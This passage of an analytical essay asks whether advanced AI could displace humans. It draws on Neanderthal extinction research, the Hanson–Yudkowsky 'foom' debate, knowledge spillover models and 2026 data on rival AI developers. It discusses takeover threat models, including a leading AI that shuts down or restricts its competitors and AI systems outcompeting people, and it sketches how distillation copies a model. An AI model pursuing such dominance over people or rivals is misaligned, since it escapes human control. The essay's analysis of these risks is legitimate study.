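Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (2021), in *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*, asked researchers to rate possible causes of the Neanderthals' extinction from 0 to 6. They invited most of the 216 respondents by email. The table gives the average rating for some of the causes and the percentage of respondents who had supported each one in their own work in the previous five years.

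| Cause | Average rating | Had supported it in their own work |
|---|---|---|
| Small population | 4.44 | 50% |
| Climate | 3.20 | 40% |
| Modern humans' social advantages | 3.19 | 36% |
| Inbreeding | 3.12 | 23% |
| Modern humans' technological advantages | 2.60 | 29% |
| Modern humans' cognitive advantages | 2.19 | 18% |

Respondents gave demographic causes an average score of 3.41, environmental causes 3.08 and competition 2.40. They also disagreed more about competition and the environment than about demography. Only 29 percent of the researchers invited by email replied, and the survey took place before the new DNA results from Belgium and France.

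The low rating for cognitive advantages counts against citing the Neanderthals as proof that the more intelligent species wins. But a high rating for small population size does not rule out competition, since competition for food can make a population small, and a small population is easier to displace.

### Absorption

The Neanderthals may also have disappeared by having children with modern humans. The archaeologists Michael Barton and Julien Riel-Salvatore simulated this in a model that gave neither side an advantage. ASU News' *Archeologists investigate Ice Age hominins' adaptability to climate change* reports that, in the model, the more numerous modern humans absorbed the Neanderthals over 1,500 generations, until they were no longer recognisable as a separate population. In *Agents of Change* (2012), they also ran versions in which one population had fewer births or more deaths than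 the other.

Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025) reach a similar result with equations in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*. In their model, small groups of modern humans repeatedly join a Neanderthal population and have children there, and after 10,000 to 30,000 years almost all of the population's DNA has come from modern humans.

Both processes look too slow for Europe. At 25 years per generation, 1,500 generations is 37,500 years, but modern humans and Neanderthals shared the continent for about 5,000. The DNA from Belgium and France is also hard to reconcile with dilution. ECOticias' *Max Planck scientists read DNA from 27 late Neanderthals* (2026) reports that none of the 27 showed any sign of recent *Homo sapiens* ancestry. If modern humans had been joining Neanderthal groups for thousands of years, some of the last Neanderthals should have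 had modern human ancestors.

Neanderthals may instead have joined modern human groups. Their children would have grown up among modern humans and would not show up in the DNA of the Neanderthals who stayed behind. The early Europeans in Romania and Bulgaria show that such mixing happened, but it probably wasn't common enough to explain the whole disappearance. Wakano and colleagues cite simulations in which even a little interbreeding along an advancing frontier gave modern humans far more Neanderthal DNA than people actually have.

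Whether the Neanderthals' absorption into modern human populations counts as extinction depends on the definition of extinction. Their way of life and distinct body type are gone, but some of their descendants are alive today.

### Why the Neanderthals did not simply copy

If modern humans had better tools, the Neanderthals could have learned to make them. This would have changed the outcome in the example with 400 Neanderthals if they had adopted the newcomers' whole culture and grown past 600 before losing it. Both groups would then have had a carrying capacity of 1,000 and settled at 625 each, enough for both to keep the rich culture. Wakano and colleagues leave copying between the species out of their model for simplicity, and say that it may or may not have happened.

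The main evidence is the Châtelperronian, a style of stone tools, bone tools and ornaments that most archaeologists attribute to late Neanderthals. Archaeologists used to think Neanderthals had learned it from modern humans, whose work it resembles in some ways. Banks and colleagues argue that it is almost certainly older than the first Aurignacian, the style associated with modern humans in western Europe. If so, the Neanderthals did not learn it from Aurignacian toolmakers. But modern humans were already in Bulgaria about 44,000 years ago, before the earliest secure Aurignacian sites in western Europe, so Neanderthals might have learned it from earlier arrivals.

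Châtelperronian and Aurignacian craftsmen used different techniques to make bone tools and ornaments, which some researchers take as proof that neither group learned from the other. Tostevin (2007), in *Social Intimacy, Artefact Visibility and Acculturation Models of Neanderthal–Modern Human Interaction*, agrees that this is evidence against the spread of techniques, but thinks that historical cases of contact between cultures undermine other arguments against borrowing. A person who sees a stranger wearing a pendant can make a similar one without learning how the stranger made it.

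Neanderthals and Africans may have exchanged ideas much earlier. They shared a method of preparing a stone core before striking a flake from it, and both improved how they attached stone points to handles. The anthropologist John Hawks writes in *Did Levallois tools make Neanderthals human?* that peoples who "could trade genes could surely also trade ideas".

Nobody knows why the last Neanderthals didn't borrow more from modern humans. They may have had little opportunity, since in places such as southern Italy the two groups hardly met. They may also have been too few to keep what they learned. A group of 400 that learned a culture that takes 600 people to maintain would lose it unless the group grew quickly, however good its teachers were. The Polar Inuit did relearn how to make kayaks and bows from a few newcomers, but those newcomers settled among them.

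### What one case can support

In the models, modern humans can replace the Neanderthals because of a modest cultural advantage, larger numbers, or chance. The actual outcome fits all three, and since it happened only once, nobody can say how often each would lead to replacement. The Denisovans also interbred with modern humans and disappeared, but there is too little evidence about them for a second test. One case cannot establish a rule that more capable populations displace less capable ones, especially when specialists doubt that a difference in capability was the main cause.

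The third premise of the argument about AI is that an AI system would be the better competitor or would secure the niche first. Kolodny and Feldman's model suggests that displacement may not require this. In the model, newcomers with no advantage can replace residents if they can keep returning after every failure and the residents cannot. AI systems can keep returning because a developer whose product fails can release another, while a human population that dies out cannot return. But the model gives vacant territory to a random band, whereas people can decide who gets their land, money and jobs.

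## How the spread of knowledge decides whether a leader stays ahead

A population that has fallen behind can recover by copying the one ahead of it, as the Polar Inuit did when they took up kayaks again. The argument's fourth premise is that the rivals of an advanced AI system could not copy it fast enough to catch up. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself so quickly that it leaves everyone else behind.

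### One question and two answers

In one post, Yudkowsky imagined two observers who have seen everything in the universe except intelligence and are now looking at early humans. One predicts that humans will build on each other's ideas and soon design complex machines. The other asks why chimpanzees, with 95 percent of the same genes, would not be 95 percent as good at it, and why humans would not trade ideas with them. The first observer answers that the effort of explaining an idea to a chimpanzee would outweigh anything the chimpanzee could ever offer in return.

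Hanson's comment on the post gave a simpler reason. Useful genes hardly ever cross from one species to another, so when early humans acquired an improvement to the brain, it could spread only as humans spread. Among humans, innovations also spread by imitation and conversation. Differences in language and culture slow this spread, but it has still limited how far the first people with an innovation could get ahead. Hanson asked what barrier would stop future innovations from spreading in the same way.

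Yudkowsky thought it was obvious that people could not use the innovations he had in mind, which were improvements to an AI's own design. Even if AIs traded these with one another, a person could not install a better algorithm in the cortex or swap in faster neurons. He argued that any technology advanced enough to do that could build a much better brain from scratch for the same effort. Hanson replied that this did not explain why one AI's discoveries would fail to reach the other AIs.

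Both of them could be right, because Hanson was asking whether one AI would displace the others and Yudkowsky whether AIs would displace people. Two weeks later Yudkowsky came close to saying this. He told Hanson that it was much easier to argue that AIs would not race ahead of each other than that AIs as a group would not race ahead of humans. Hanson's answer to that danger was that AIs would need property rights and other institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and would not want to threaten those institutions by attacking people.

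People can benefit from an AI's discoveries without having its abilities. A patient can take a drug without understanding how an AI designed it, but a drug designer who competes with the AI for work needs to be able to design the next one. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) adds that nobody may have much reason to help people catch up. He compares them to North Koreans. An outsider could in principle sneak past the border guards and open a shop to supply them, but unless the outsider cared about North Koreans, the money would earn more elsewhere. Similarly, an AI would get a better return from improving another machine than from helping people.

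### What first movers gained in the past

Hanson's *Outside View of Singularity* (2008) argues from history that when lineages cannot share information, a new insight spreads mainly because those who have it displace those who don't. Displacement should decrease as sharing improves. Hanson also thought that interdependent groups find it harder to displace each other. Britain started the industrial revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained more on outsiders.

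*History of Transition Inequality* puts rough numbers on this. In Europe, Africa and Bali, invading farmers seem to have contributed only 20 to 50 percent of the later population. The rest came from locals who learned to farm in time to survive. Western Europe had about 18 percent of the world's population in 1500, and probably no more than half of the people alive today descend from those Europeans. Hanson concludes that starting the industrial revolution multiplied their relative number of descendants by less than 2.5. (Half divided by 18 percent is nearer 2.8, but the gain is modest either way.)

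This evidence is weaker than it looks. Hanson wrote before geneticists had sequenced many ancient genomes. They have since found that Europe's early farmers descended mostly from people who had migrated from Anatolia, so farming spread there more by displacement than he thought. Counting descendants also misses other kinds of loss. By 1900 European empires ruled much of Asia and Africa. They hadn't replaced the people who lived there, but those people had lost control of their future. Knowledge of steam engines and rifles reached them too late to prevent this.

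Hanson's other example was Douglas Engelbart, who tried in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help his team build better computer tools. In 1968 the team showed an audience of a thousand the first computer mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Few groups have been so far ahead in such an important technology. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, his team dispersed, and other people developed his ideas. Hanson thought this happened because good tools take thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky did not accept the comparison, because a mouse does not change its user's brain.

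A commenter on *Outside View of Singularity* also pointed out that AI can be harder to copy than farming or machinery. A neighbour can work out how to farm by watching a farmer, and a competitor can buy a machine and take it apart, but outsiders have much less to study when a company keeps its AI's code on its own server.

### Whether AIs can use each other's improvements

Yudkowsky also doubted that improvements would pass between AIs, because researchers in 2008 were building AI in many incompatible ways. He thought that two AIs that had each learned about apples would in effect store their knowledge in different languages, and that an AI would usually find it easier to learn something afresh than to import it. Hanson expected this variety to disappear. He wrote that new technologies usually begin in many forms and then settle on one, after which competitors work on small variations and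 can use one another's improvements.

Hanson's prediction was the better one. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective on both men's predictions, points out that most AI developers came to use neural networks, mostly of a single design, the transformer. A better transformer helps with speech, images and text. Developers can adapt a language model to handle pictures, and can sometimes merge two image generators by averaging their numerical parameters. The retrospective finds Yudkowsky clearly right about Cyc, a hand-written database of common-sense facts that Hanson considered promising. By 2013 Yudkowsky had moved some way towards Hanson's view, partly because chess programs had improved faster once their programmers shared code.

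A common design lets companies use each other's improvements, but it gives them no reason to share. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper compares AI projects to hedge funds, which keep their methods secret because the methods lose value when others use them. The time an advance takes to reach rival developers therefore has to be measured, and the next section covers the evidence.

### Copies and rivals

Economists call it "knowledge spillover" when one firm's discoveries reach its rivals. Spillover narrows a leader's advantage. But knowledge also spreads within a lineage, from one copy of a model to the others, which can widen the advantage by letting the leader learn faster.

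Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks that digital systems are far better than people at this second kind of sharing. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, starts with computers that, like brains, rely on the quirks of their own hardware. What such a computer knows dies with it, unless a younger one learns to imitate its outputs, and he calls this kind of education "slow and painful". Digital models can share what they learn in a different way:

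1. The developer runs many identical copies of a model and gives each one different data.
2. Each copy works out how to change its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, to take account of the data it saw.
3. The copies average these changes, and every copy adopts the result.

Each copy then benefits from data it never saw. In *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, an interview excerpt from CEOInterviews, Hinton says that copies with a trillion connections exchange roughly a trillion bits each time. A spoken sentence carries about 100 bits, according to *Hinton*, Daniliants's notes on one of his lectures. By those figures, one exchange equals ten billion sentences. A person speaking one sentence every five seconds, without sleeping, would need about 1,600 years to say them all.

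The comparison somewhat overstates the machines' advantage. Many of the trillion bits may carry very little information, while a short sentence can convey a lot to a listener who already knows most of the background. MIT Sloan also quotes Hinton as saying that whenever one model learns anything, all the others know it, which is true of copies that are training together. But when a copy finds a clever solution for a customer, other copies don't learn it unless the developer uses it in training or saves it where they can read it.

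A more important limit is that this averaging generally works only between models with the same design and closely related weights. A rival company's model usually has to learn by imitation instead. The company can read the leader's papers, hire its staff, or use distillation, which means training its own model on the leader's outputs. Distillation is still much faster than human schooling, because a model can be trained on millions of answers.

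An AI system's weights are also easy to copy, which creates a risk for the leader that humans never faced from chimpanzees. If someone steals the weights, or the company publishes them, a rival can run the whole system as soon as it finds enough computers.

Any AI company can pool what copies of its AI learn, so pooling favours one company over another only if it has more copies or better data. It favours all of them over people, who have to teach each new accountant separately. In a guest post for Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate, Carl Shulman described the consequences for emulations, hypothetical computer copies of human brains, but his reasoning applies to any worker that its owner can copy. The owner pays to train one emulation in a new skill, then makes as many copies of it as there are jobs. The copies can outbid untrained emulations for computers to run on, so even a small difference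 in productivity leads to a large difference in market share. Shulman expected repeated waves of what he called "competitive niche exclusion".

### A simple model of the lead

A small model can show how learning within a lineage and spillover to rivals combine. Its numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured these rates. Let L be the logarithm of the leader's capability and F the logarithm of the follower's, so that equal differences between L and F correspond to equal ratios of capability.

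dL/dt = g

dF/dt = f + c × (L − F)

- g is the rate at which the leader improves. Pooling what many copies learn makes it larger.
- f is the rate at which the follower would improve by its own efforts.
- c measures spillover, or how quickly the follower learns from the leader. The further behind it is, the more it has to learn, so c multiplies the gap between them.

The gap, L − F, grows at a rate of g − f minus c times the gap. It stops changing when it reaches:

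(g − f) / c

Suppose that g is 2 a year, so the leader's capability doubles about every four months, and that f is 1 and c is 2. The gap settles at 0.5, so the leader is about 1.6 times as capable as the follower. At 2 a year, the leader takes three months to gain 0.5, so the follower stays three months behind.

In this model, a head start does not last. If the leader begins 20 times as capable as the follower, its advantage falls to about 2.3 times after one year and 1.7 times after two. Its only lasting advantage comes from improving faster. But if c is zero, the gap grows by 1 every year without limit, and after ten years the leader is about 22,000 times as capable.

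More spillover can cancel the effect of faster learning within the leader's lineage on the gap. If pooling raises the lineage's learning rate, g, from 2 to 3, the gap doubles from 0.5 to 1. Doubling the spillover rate, c, then brings it back to 0.5.

Now suppose that AI speeds up everyone's research tenfold, so that g is 20 and f is 10, while c stays at 2. The follower is still three months behind. But the leader now gains 5 in three months instead of 0.5, so it is about 150 times as capable as the follower.

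| | g | f | c | Follower's lag | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival AI | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 months | 1.6 times |
| Rival AI, no spillover | 2 | 1 | 0 | Grows by 6 months a year | Grows without limit |
| Rival AI, all research ten times faster | 20 | 10 | 2 | 3 months | 150 times |
| People | 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 4 years | 3,000 times |

The last row treats people as followers who do not improve by their own efforts and who learn from the leader an eighth as quickly as a rival AI does. The leader is then thousands of times as capable as people, though only slightly ahead of its AI rival. These results illustrate the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky, since c can be high between AIs and low between AIs and people.

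The size of a lead therefore depends on how fast the leader is advancing as well as on the lag in months. If we make the rough assumption that the leader's advantage in capability equals the fitness ratio in Chesson's condition for coexistence, a rival facing a 1.6-fold advantage could survive at a niche overlap of up to about 0.6. With a 150-fold advantage, the overlap would have to be below 0.007.

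In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky describes a case in which a lead of only seven days is enough for one AI to shut down or restrict all its competitors. For a seven-day lead to amount to a 150-fold advantage, the leader would have to double its capability about once a day. Whether anything could improve that fast depends mainly on how much each advance in AI speeds up the next. At the other extreme, he describes a world in which nobody can solve 90 percent of a problem before someone else has solved 88 percent of it. He leans towards the outcome where one AI pulls ahead, but says that policy might determine which outcome occurs if the two are closely balanced.

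The model leaves out a lot. It treats capability as a single number, but a company 150 times as capable at designing drugs still has to wait for clinical trials. The leader can also reduce c by keeping secrets, or raise it by selling a product that others can study. The biggest simplification is the assumption that a follower always learns faster when it is further behind, but chimpanzees are very far behind people and have learned almost nothing from them.

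### Why chimpanzees did not catch up

Hanson's genetic barrier explains why chimpanzees did not get human brains. If human success depends mostly on accumulated culture, as Boyd and colleagues argue, it is less obvious why chimpanzees could not pick up some of the culture. Richard Ngo considers this in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He thinks that chimpanzees have fairly good general intelligence and social skills but seriously lack language, imitation and teaching, and he offers three possible reasons, with very rough odds of each being the most important:

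- Natural selection did not favour these skills directly (45 percent). Language is no use to the first animal that has it, and a listener may take the information and give nothing back.
- The skills would not have been much use to an animal with a chimpanzee's other abilities (40 percent).
- They were too complex for such an animal to acquire (15 percent).

The skills could be almost useless to one species and decisive for another, because a small difference in copying accuracy has a large effect on how long a technique lasts. If each learner has a 90 percent chance of copying a technique correctly, the first to get it wrong will on average be the tenth. At 95 percent it is the twentieth, and at 99 percent the hundredth. A species that is only slightly better at copying can therefore keep techniques for much longer and has far more time to improve them, so two species whose individuals differ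 little could end up with very different abilities.

If AI has a threshold like this, the first developer to cross it could suddenly move much faster than the others. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, doubts that the speedup would be so abrupt. In an argument that Ngo quotes, he says that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill at technology or culture, so simple changes that would have helped could go unused for a very long time. He expects AI developers to find such changes early and in small steps, because they are always trying to make their systems more useful.

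Ngo thinks that developers could overlook something too. The field dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in their book *Perceptrons*. Engineers also leave most of a modern AI system's details to an automatic training process that they do not fully understand. Ngo gave only a 30 percent chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement. One commenter replied that Christiano could be right even if developers search poorly, because usefulness should rise fairly steadily as long as they keep judging their systems by it.

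In an online conversation with Yudkowsky in late 2021, Ngo said that humans had advanced so fast partly because of a sharp shift to culture, which would not happen when people train AI. He argued that humans would have developed more gradually if there had been another intelligent species to learn culture from. AI systems can learn from humans, who can also do what the systems cannot yet do.

Yudkowsky answered that AI would have advantages that early humans lacked. Developers can keep scaling up an AI, whereas nobody can enlarge a brain at will or join several together. Ngo objected that it was hard to improve a neural network's performance by giving it more computing power while it ran. This was a fair objection in 2021, but developers now put thousands of agents to work on a single problem. Yudkowsky also thought it was a mistake to treat the rise of culture as a unique event. He expected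 that if human history had a threshold, the history of AI would have some too, even if nobody could say in advance what they were.

Vinding argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that the most important step cannot be repeated. Humans went from having no symbolic language to having one, and from having no technology that builds on earlier technology to having a great deal, which he calls zero-to-one differences. People already have a theory of evolution and can predict the movements of the planets, so an AI can improve on this knowledge but cannot take the step from no science to some. Vinding also points out that most of the change came long after the human and chimpanzee lines split, and that it happened in networks of people exchanging ideas. He therefore thinks it unlikely that an improvement to one machine would take it far ahead of everyone else.

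This is a good argument against a single AI suddenly racing ahead, which is what Vinding mainly wants to rule out. It is a much weaker reason to think that people will keep up. Thousands of AI systems that build on one another's work would be the kind of network he credits for human success. And even if nobody can invent language a second time, there may be other steps from zero to one. For example, copies of an AI model can transfer what they know directly to one another, which people cannot do at all.

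Vinding also uses chess to argue that the best humans are closer to perfection than people assume. On the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, a beginner is at about 300, the highest rating any human has reached is 2882, and perfect play would be at about 3600 by some estimates. This puts the best human much closer to perfect play than to a beginner. But by Vinding's own figures, a player 700 points behind would score only about 1.5 percent against the stronger one, so the best human would still lose almost every game against a perfect player.

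Chess also shows how both sides of the 2008 debate can be right. Developers of the strongest programs share many of their methods, and no single program has shut out the rest. Anyone can download a program that plays better than the world champion. Professional players learn from these programs every day, but they cannot copy a program's ability into their own brains, and none of these players can win a match against one.

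## How quickly advances reach rival AI developers

No AI developer pulled far ahead of its rivals in 2026. First place on the Intelligence Index, a score that the AI testing company Artificial Analysis calculates from several tests, passed from one company to another at least five times that year. If a leading developer's advantages never reached its rivals, one company would probably have pulled far ahead by now.

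OpenAI began the year in first place with 50 points, ahead of Anthropic with 49 and Google with 48, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. By February, Google led Anthropic by 57 to 53, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later held first place until Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 overtook it, according to Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*.

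Anthropic was also first on 27 October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) gave 58 points to Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A day later, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked Google first with 59, although only selected users could use its model. Anthropic regained the lead in November with the 65 points listed in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. OpenAI was then second and Google third with 61, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

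Some of these leads are too small to mean much, and the ranking depends on the test. In late October, five companies each had the best score on at least one of the index's nine tests: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot. Lee found OpenAI ahead in math and Anthropic ahead in software engineering (*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first in November, when it was second on the Intelligence Index. Scores also depend on how much computing a model uses per answer. Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much per task.

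Google's results over the year are better evidence than any single ranking, because Google fell far behind and then recovered. It released no new flagship model for seven months after February. Its next one scored 23 points higher than the model that had led in February, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Four weeks later, Google was briefly first again.

### How far open-weight models trail

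Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show how long the leaders' abilities take to become available to everyone else. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding, for each major open-weight release, the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

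The lag at release therefore understates the typical lag, which grows by a day every day until the next good open-weight model comes out. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, averaged the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and got four months. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. This test is lenient, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5 percent of resampled versions of the data. Requiring it to have the higher score raises the average to six months.

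Other estimates cover different abilities. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that models can complete, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* separates tests with published questions from tests with secret ones. The estimates come from different dates, so some of the differences between them may reflect real change over time.

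| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, on 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for early 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private tests | 8 to 10 months |

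The private tests are probably more reliable, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do this more aggressively. In October, Artificial Analysis changed its index so that 60 percent of it came from tests with private questions or answers. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader on the old version and 12 points behind on the new one. But the new tests were also harder, which could have widened the gap by itself.

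Whether the lag is shrinking depends on the measure. In June 2026, Dborin extended the trend on the Intelligence Index in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) and projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December. He didn't believe the projection, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

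The history of the gap is just as uncertain. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the widest gap, nearly 10 months, in December 2024, while *How far behind are open models?* puts the narrowest in January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a much better model between those dates, but that can't explain why the gap has since shrunk in one analysis and grown in the other. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, argues that any fixed set of benchmarks misleads over several years, because old tests become too easy to separate good models and new ones are too hard for old models. Epoch AI's own estimate of the average gap was three months for January 2023 to October 2025 and four months in early 2026. The safest reading is that open-weight models have trailed the leaders by several months, with no clear trend.

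If progress speeds up, a leading developer's advantage can grow even when its rivals stay the same number of months behind. Mozilla calculated that closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models could, because closed models were 4.4 months ahead and the length of task they could complete was doubling every 5.5 months. The evaluation group METR reported in November 2026 that the doubling time was now about 3.6 months. At that rate, with the same 4.4-month lead, closed models could complete tasks 2.3 times as long as open-weight models could.

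### How rivals learn from a leader

Rivals can learn a method from a published paper. Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017, and a year later OpenAI released its first GPT model, which used it. Keeping a method secret does not always gain much more time. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, but did not publish its training method. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, 130 days later, with a paper explaining how it had trained R1. Companies are less open about data. Mozilla examined 16 notable open-weight releases and found that none disclosed its training data in the detail that the standard definition of open source requires.

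Staff who change employers bring unwritten knowledge with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, whose model ranked above OpenAI's in November 2026. Two of the three founders of the French company Mistral came from Meta. Mistral started in April 2023 and by September had released a small model that competed well with Meta's own. California, where many AI companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that forbid employees from joining a competitor. It is hard to tell how much of these companies' progress is due to spillover, because good researchers bring talent as well as knowledge.

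Open weights give a rival a finished model. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code. A company that downloads the weights can run the model, study it and train it further, but it does not learn how to build the next one.

Distillation gives a rival some of a model's abilities even when the weights are secret. It usually works like this:

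1. The rival writes a large number of questions that call for the skill it wants, such as programming.
2. It sends them to the leader's model and records the answers, including any reasoning the model shows.
3. It throws out bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
4. It trains its own model to produce the remaining answers.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows how well a model can learn from another model's outputs. DeepSeek trained smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its R1 model. One of the Alibaba models then solved 72.6 percent of the problems from a difficult mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead used trial and error to teach a model of the same size to reason, without examples from R1, that model solved 47 percent.

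DeepSeek was using its own model as the teacher, but American companies say Chinese developers have also used American models this way. In January 2025, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic also said, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. These are accusations by competitors with an interest in tighter rules against Chinese companies. Even if they are true, they do not show how much of the Chinese models' ability came from distillation.

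Distillation transfers some things much better than others. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. The models impressed human raters at first, but they had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. They improved little on tasks that the examples didn't cover and were still less accurate than ChatGPT on facts. DeepSeek's later success suggests that distillation works better when the student model is already capable and the examples focus on one skill. In either case, the rival has to wait for the leader to build the teacher model, and it doesn't learn how the leader built it.

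Stealing a model's weights would transfer the most to a rival, but there is little public evidence of such theft, because thieves hide it and victims may not notice it or may choose not to disclose it. In the best-known case, a leak, Meta gave selected researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, was convicted in January 2026 of stealing AI secrets for the benefit of China, but those secrets concerned Google's chips and data centres.

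### What holds rivals back

Matching an old model takes far fewer chips than building a new leader, which weakens the most obvious barrier to rivals, a shortage of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, and that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵, or 11 times as many, to train GPT-5, released in August 2025. The two models scored 148 and 150 on Epoch AI's index, a difference that could be chance. Epoch AI calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative, but the conclusion would hold unless the true ratio were very different. A rival also needs chips to serve customers, and it needs more of them if its model uses a lot of computing to give its best answers.

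Money and data favour companies that already have many users. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that only revenue from AI brings further investment, and that closed developers may be able to train their models directly on users' feedback. Developers who publish weights for others to run see much less of that feedback. The article also argues that open-weight models never quite catch up because, by the time they can do a task far more cheaply, the best closed models can do something more valuable that people will pay extra for.

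Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, though it has changed the rules several times. Chinese open-weight developers were nonetheless ahead of American ones on 3 December, according to Raschka's figures. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, nearly three months further behind than the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. But this comparison is a poor test of the policy, because the strongest American companies keep their best models closed, and Chinese developers might have been closer to those companies, or ahead of them, without the restrictions.

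Secrecy blocks some of the ways advances spread better than others. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons, which made its outputs less useful for training rival models. A company can also limit who uses a model. Neither measure stops a rival from solving the same problem independently.

### Finding the same thing separately

In October 2026, two companies' AI systems separately disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem in which a long list of simple conditions must all be made true at once. It held that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the size of the problem. OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October, and Anthropic then posted its own. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal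 Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input.

That was ten days before OpenAI's release, so Anthropic's model could not have copied the published proof. Publication did speed up later work. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

In early December the same two companies announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) does not name the algorithms or describe the methods, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies found the same weaknesses or how many weeks apart the discoveries were.

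Cybersecurity offers a less certain example. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and called it the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own from start to finish. It gave access only to trusted organisations so that they could fix their software first. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu also had strong abilities of this kind. Because access was so limited, Zhipu probably had little chance to distil Mythos Preview. It may have learned from other models or developed these abilities by improving its own.

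Parallel discovery is unsurprising when companies start from the same published research, use similar designs and have comparable numbers of chips. A rival can also benefit from knowing that something is possible. When OpenAI previewed o1, other developers learned that training a model to reason at length was worth the expense, even though they did not know how OpenAI had done it. That knowledge is a spillover, but a very small one compared with receiving the method.

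Secrecy can slow copying much more than it can slow parallel discovery. In the simple model of a leader and a follower, secrecy lowers the spillover rate, c, but not the follower's own rate of improvement, f. If f is nearly as high as the leader's rate, the gap stays small for a long time even when c is zero.

Two dramatic cases are not enough to estimate how often AI companies match each other's discoveries. An estimate would also have to count the discoveries that no other company matched.

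### The models outsiders cannot test

The main weakness of these rankings and lag estimates is that they leave out models companies keep private. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the strongest can be released safely. Raschka and Epoch AI acknowledge that private models could make the true lag longer than they estimate.

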